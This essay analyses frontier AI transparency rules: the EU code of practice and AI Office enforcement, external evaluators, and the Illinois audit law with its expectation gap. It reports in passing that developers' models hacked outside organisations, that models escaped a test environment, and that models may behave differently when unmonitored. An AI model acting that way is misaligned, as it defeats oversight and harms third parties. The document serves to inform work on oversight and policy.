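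Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to economic security, privacy and democracy. This is much broader than California's list, though a company can still conclude that some of the other risks are not systemic.

### The report to the AI Office

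A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a covered model on the EU market. These are its main contents:

| Part | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| Model | How the company built it, the versions in use, how it should behave, and how the company uses it to develop or test other models |
| Reasons for release | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would fail, and how the company made the decision |
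| Tests | All relevant results, the methods and elicitation, human scores where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Risks | Estimates of likelihood and severity, assumptions about use, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out |
| Safeguards | What they are, why they are adequate, and their limits |
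| Outside testers | Their reports if available, or the reason there were none |
| Next six months | How the company plans to develop the model further, and how future models may differ |

The code requires companies to give the AI Office roughly what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports in 2025, such as sample questions and full details of elicitation.

The random samples are a good idea because a company cannot pick the most flattering ones, but five are too few to reveal rare behaviour reliably. If a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, the chance that five random samples include an example is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The AI Office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, and companies must also hand over any run that is important for understanding a risk.

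The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report must explain the reasons for release and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but does not have to include the full test results. Officials could therefore have the company's conclusion for three weeks before they see all the evidence for it.

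Companies must update the report if something seriously undermines their reasons for release, such as an incident or a large gain in the model's abilities. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or they are about to release a better one. Companies cannot redact anything in the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

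### When the public gets a summary

The duty to the public is much weaker. A signatory must publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It does not have to publish one if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets certain conditions.

The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards or security. The code sets no deadline for publication and, unlike California's law, does not require the company to describe what it removed.

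The code also does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the company will normally decide first. The case for publishing is strong for a model that is very good at hacking, because hospitals and software maintainers can reduce the risk only if they know about it. But a company could argue that only governments and a few specialists can do anything useful with information about a model that might help design a pathogen.

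Companies' response to a different EU summary rule gives reason to doubt that they will publish much. The AI Act requires developers to summarise their training data, whether or not a summary is judged necessary. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many had provided only sketchy information, or none, by August 2026.

Signatories must also summarise their safety frameworks for the public, under the same test of necessity. Outsiders can use these summaries to check companies against the code. For example, the code requires measurable risk tiers for all four risks that signatories must always assess, but OpenAI's summary, the Frontier Governance Framework, has none for harmful manipulation. The company may have defined them in the full version, which only the AI Office can demand to see.

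A framework summary describes the company's rules, but readers need a separate document to learn how the company applied them to a particular model. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains far more detail than the code requires in a model summary. But a high-level description of the results should arguably include the missing tier for loss of control. The full model report should at least show the AI Office how OpenAI used its tiers to decide that Astra's risks were acceptable.

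### Outside tests and how companies can avoid them

Signatories must have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These testers need suitable access, which may include a version with few safeguards, and enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for preparing, running and analysing tests for most risks. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo Research had three days with Astra. This doesn't prove either developer broke the code, because experienced testers with existing tests may need less time and the developers may also have relied on other evaluators.

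External evaluators must also not depend financially on the developer. The AI Office is working on a system to score their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may release the model without one, provided it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and accounts for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is reasonable in a young field with few good evaluators. However, strict scoring by the AI Office could reduce the number of qualified evaluators and make the exception easier to use.

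The code also gives independent evaluators free access to models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These findings could give the public more information than the summaries do, but they come only after people have started using the model.

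### Passing an old judgement on to a new model

The exception for similar models is more important, because a company that uses it can skip the outside tests before release, the outside access afterwards and the public summary. The company must still send the AI Office a model report explaining why the exception applies.

The company first needs a "safe reference model", which is a model it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky. Unless this model was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, it must also have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report.

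The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It is also stricter than companies sometimes are when they reuse old arguments. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 repeated an earlier risk rating even though the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests. If those tests included the relevant benchmarks and the gains were more than minor, Opus 5.5 would not qualify for the exception with Mythos 5.1 as its reference.

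Under the exception, a mistake about the first model carries over to every model that relies on it. Suppose the first assessment missed a dangerous ability, and a new outside test would have a 40% chance of finding it. If the company released three similar models and outsiders tested each one independently, the chance that at least one test would find the ability is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the company used the exception for all three, there would be no outside tests before release. The chance of finding the ability would be lower than 78% if the three tests shared blind spots, but it could hardly be worse than with no tests.

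The AI Office only has to have received the reference model's report, not agreed with it. The rule is looser for models from before July 2025, which may never have been assessed under the code. The looser rule matters less each month, because a new model can rely on one of these older models only if it is hardly more capable than a model from mid-2025.

A company can also more easily meet the requirement that it know of no important differences if it has not looked hard for them. This is a particular problem for loss-of-control risk, because two models with the same benchmark scores can behave differently from each other when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.

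If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped, and people may be using the newer models throughout that time. The code limits this problem by treating a serious incident with a similar model as grounds for updating a model report, but it requires the update only within a "reasonable" time.

### What a regulator can make of the reports

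An official with the full report is much less likely than a newspaper reader to mistake a score for a guarantee, because the official can see how hard the testers tried, what they assumed about attackers, and what would undermine the conclusion. The EU's AI Office can also demand more documents and run its own tests, while California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries and cannot inspect a model.

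Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a developer can meet the code's requirements while disclosing little, because it largely decides what is relevant and how to justify it. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice, in Astra's system card, to count refusals as successes in capability tests. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses another 30 scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but an official comparing Astra's score with that of a model whose developer counted refusals as failures could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

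Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of the points at which developers make judgements like this, so that each company has to explain its choices in the same places. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns of a similar problem with biological risks, where differences in methods, human comparisons and formats make developers' tests hard to compare. It adds that developers have paid less consistent attention to programmes that give trusted users special access, which can change a model's biological risk.

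The AI Office also needs enough people to read the reports and repeat some of the tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026).

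### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

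The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported that the office asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says they concerned the summer's incidents, in which the two companies' models had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, a sign that it reads them critically. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more details, including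 how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. This includes cyberattacks that fall far short of California's threshold. But legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because it is unclear how far it covers models still in development. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. If IAPP's reading is right, the EU has the same gap as California for models that escape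 during testing.

In 2026, EU legislators amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models still began on the original date. The next step may be to place evaluators inside the companies. Hungary has proposed sending EU safety teams into the leading developers, and in late November the AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for expert advice on "embedded evaluations".

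### What silence from Brussels means

The AI Office does not approve models before release, and the code does not require a company to wait for the office to respond to a report. A model can therefore be on sale across Europe before the office has assessed it. If the company uses the extra 15 business days, officials may not have the full report on launch day.

Customers who know that the regulator receives a full report, and who hear of no objection, could easily conclude that the regulator found nothing wrong. A company could encourage this conclusion by advertising that it has signed the code. The AI Office could make the misunderstanding less likely by stating publicly which reports it has received and which it has reviewed, without revealing their contents.

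Much of the early warning also stays with the AI Office. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and describe how their future models may differ from current ones. Employers, hospitals and software maintainers would find rough versions of these forecasts very useful, but the code does not expressly require companies to include them in the public summaries. The AI Office cannot simply publish the forecasts itself, because the Act requires it to protect developers' trade secrets and other confidential information.

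The first enforcement requests show how little the public may hear. In August Virkkunen confirmed that some developers had received them but would not say which. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, more than a month before Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about the requests. If OpenAI was among the August recipients, as seems likely, Astra's first users could not have known that the regulator was already questioning the company about safety.

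## The Illinois audit law and whether outside checks make a report read as a certificate

Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California leaves outside involvement in risk assessments optional, and the EU's code of practice asks for outside tests of the models. An Illinois auditor instead checks whether a company followed the law's rules on managing and disclosing risks. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe, though some press coverage suggests otherwise.

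### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's SB 53. It applies to the same large developers and requires the same kinds of safety framework and transparency report. It adds a requirement that developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier for outsiders to collect and compare. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

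A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements cover the safety framework, the transparency reports, the confidential summaries about internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

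Companies must follow their own frameworks, so the auditor also checks whether they did. Suppose a company promises that two outside experts will review the biology results of every new model before release. The auditor would check that they did, but would not have to judge whether two experts were enough or whether they reached the right conclusion.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether a developer complies with its own framework, not on a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. That is mainly right, but the law goes slightly further, because the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company says its new model poses a low risk, the auditor may have to check whether it had reasonable grounds for saying so. This is the closest the audit comes to judging the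 model, and a statement made on reasonable grounds can still be wrong.

The audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section of the law. A company that failed to report an incident could presumably still get a clean audit, unless the failure also broke a promise in its framework.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention access to the models, so an auditor could finish without running any tests.

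The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the methods and evidence used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the company may also redact the copy it gives them.

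Companies choose and pay their auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier AI safety but doesn't need a licence.

The audit is yearly, but new models come out much more often. Anthropic released at least five between June and November 2026, and an audit that ended in May would have covered none of them. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit report, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

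Only the attorney general can sue for the law's main penalties. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, violations include skipping the audit and a company's failure to follow its own framework. An audit report that describes such a failure would therefore give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

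The Illinois law gives companies a reason to promise less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input", because a company that never solicits input has not broken it. California's law creates the same incentive, but Illinois's yearly audit strengthens it because broken promises are more likely to be discovered.

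### "Prove their most powerful systems are safe"

The Illinois law requires only a transparency report before release, not an audit or proof of safety. Yet two days after the signing, PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reported that companies would have to "prove their most powerful systems are safe" before the public could use them.

Other descriptions were less wrong but could still mislead. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* uses the phrase in its headline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which the law firm wrote for developers, refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". The headline on another law firm's article, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), leaves out "safety" but still mentions "third-party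 audits of AI models". All three describe an audit of a company's compliance as an audit of its products. A reader would naturally assume that a model that has been through a "safety audit" is safe.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. Wisor called the law "a huge step forward" but wants outsiders to judge how risky models are and whether they are ready for release.

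Dougherty's article also reports that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough, but the final version of the state's law requires none. The legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center, it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries as Illinois, with the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the same maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, a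 phrase missing from the Illinois law. Large developers must also register with the state, name their main owners, and renew the registration every two years. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of registered companies. A company could truthfully advertise that it is "registered with New York State under the RAISE Act", which might sound like approval even though no audit had taken place.

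### What an audit could add to a company's own report

When a developer publishes a risk assessment, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer left out a bad result or tested the same version it released, but an auditor with enough access can find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what this access should include: the inside of the model, training records, the use of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Some of the contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the idea.

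Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest of the company. A company's best-known product may be well protected while an internal model has far wider permissions. A harmless-looking change, such as giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter, can make earlier findings obsolete. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm when other software breaks the task into small steps. A company can also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who took them could run the model without any safeguards.

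OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, before the public had Astra or its system card. An auditor examining only released products would have had no reason to look at that environment. If the audit had covered the whole company, the auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests and who was monitoring them.

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's time and access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

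| Level | Time and access | What a clean result supports | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the safeguards have no obvious failures | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
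| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and earlier findings still hold | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
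| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Short-notice inspections, records that reveal tampering, and checks of the hardware | The company is complying even if it would cheat given the chance | Entirely new ways to evade the checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the third at least very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level.

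The second level is closest to what Illinois requires, because its auditors also look at internal documents and controls. But auditors at that level also test models and repeat some of the company's own tests, which Illinois does not require. An Illinois audit could therefore cover the paperwork thoroughly but reveal less about a model's abilities than a three-week test at the lowest level. The law doesn't require the auditor to state a level of assurance, so readers would have to work it out from the description of the methods.

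Even a good audit of records can miss violations. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in a year and skips a required step in four of them. If the auditor examines 20 at random, the chance of missing all four is about 65%. The auditor would have to examine about 105 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A careful auditor would focus on the riskiest decisions instead of choosing at random, but someone first has to identify them.

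The industry group TechNet objected to the Illinois audit requirement because private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Other industry groups also called it premature, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The NYU Stern Center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework is a fairly modest task.

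I think the reply works for specific promises, since an auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether two experts reviewed a result. It works less well for the ban on misleading statements, because the auditor may have to decide what counts as a reasonable view of a catastrophe that has never happened. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough.

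The law's protection of auditors' independence is also weak. Illinois bans payment by result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. The Illinois law requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but includes none of these measures.

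### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have long had trouble with what they call the expectation gap. An audit usually provides "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no major misstatements, which leaves some chance of error, but many people believe it guarantees the absence of fraud. A company can also keep accurate accounts and have a terrible business. An investor who takes the auditor's signature as a sign that the company is sound makes much the same mistake as someone who takes a system card as proof that a model is safe.

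Auditors can also fail to do what they promised. Clearer wording can't fix that, though it can correct readers' mistaken expectations. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

The gap may be wider for AI. An investor who reads "audited accounts" at least knows that the auditor looked at the accounts, but someone who reads "audited AI model" may not know whether the auditor looked at the model. Under the Illinois law, the reader would have to understand that the company followed its framework, that nobody had judged whether the framework was good enough, and that even a good framework doesn't guarantee a safe model.

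Nobody appears to have tested experimentally how people read a system card, or whether an audit makes them more likely to think that a model is safe. Coverage of the Illinois law is suggestive, but it consists of a handful of articles written before any audit had taken place. The history of financial auditing is stronger evidence that the problem will last. According to Brundage and colleagues, the gap has persisted there even after major reforms, and investors have had far more practice at reading audit reports than the public has had with AI.

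A simple experiment could test whether mentioning an audit makes a report read as a certificate. Researchers could show people the same short summary of a system card in three versions: by itself, with the words "independently audited", and with those words plus a sentence explaining that the auditor had not judged whether the model was safe. They would then ask people whether an outside expert had found the model safe.

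Suppose 30% of people who saw the plain summary wrongly said yes, and 45% of those who saw the word "audited" did. With about 160 people per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the extra sentence cut wrong answers from 45% to 35%, they would need about 375 people per version, or 1,125 across all three, for the same chance of detecting that improvement. The study would probably cost far less than the cheapest audit.

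The NYU Stern Center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency could also test how ordinary readers understand any wording before recommending it. Illinois has time to do both before 2028.

### Whether clear wording is enough

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state what the auditor did and did not examine, the level of assurance, the conclusions, and the reasoning behind them. Their example of a conclusion at the lowest assurance level describes a three-week evaluation that "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". It is hard to turn this into "the model is safe" without cutting most of it. A hospital or government department choosing a model would probably read the whole sentence, and might ask for a longer test.

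Most people will see something shorter than the full audit report. Illinois requires the company to publish a high-level summary of the audit, but doesn't require the auditor to write or approve that summary. A company might announce that it "passed an independent audit" and link to the full report, and a headline could easily shorten this to "passed safety audit".

Grades can also mislead, because the levels measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 3, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. But many readers would assume that a company with a level 3 audit is safer than one with a level 1 audit, just as they would assume that a hotel with more stars is better. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the results are published, so most published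 reports may be favourable. Readers would then usually see high levels alongside favourable findings, and would have few chances to learn that a high level doesn't mean a company is safe.

The paper's commercial case for auditing makes people more likely to read a report as a certificate. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies with good audits will win customers, investors and government contracts. That works only if buyers treat an audit as a sign of quality, and a company that has paid $1 million for one will want to advertise it. They offer a partial remedy, a "live certification" that would be flagged or downgraded when the model, its safeguards or its uses changed significantly. This would handle out-of-date audits much better than a yearly report does. But it would also turn the audit into an actual certificate, and people who saw that it was still valid might not check what it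 covered.

I still think audits with clear limits are better than none. Without them, the public has to rely on the company's account of whether it followed its own rules, and a false report that nobody checked is harder to correct than a misunderstanding of what an honest audit covered. Scope statements will help most if they appear wherever the company mentions the audit, not only in the full report. For an Illinois audit, one sentence would be enough: "The auditor checked whether we followed the law and our own safety framework, not whether our models are safe."

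Illinois doesn't require such a sentence, but its ban on misleading statements might discourage the worst claims. A company that advertised an Illinois audit as proof that its model could not cause a catastrophe would probably break the law. But a company could still print the true statement "Independently audited under Illinois law" beside the name of a model the auditor had never tested.
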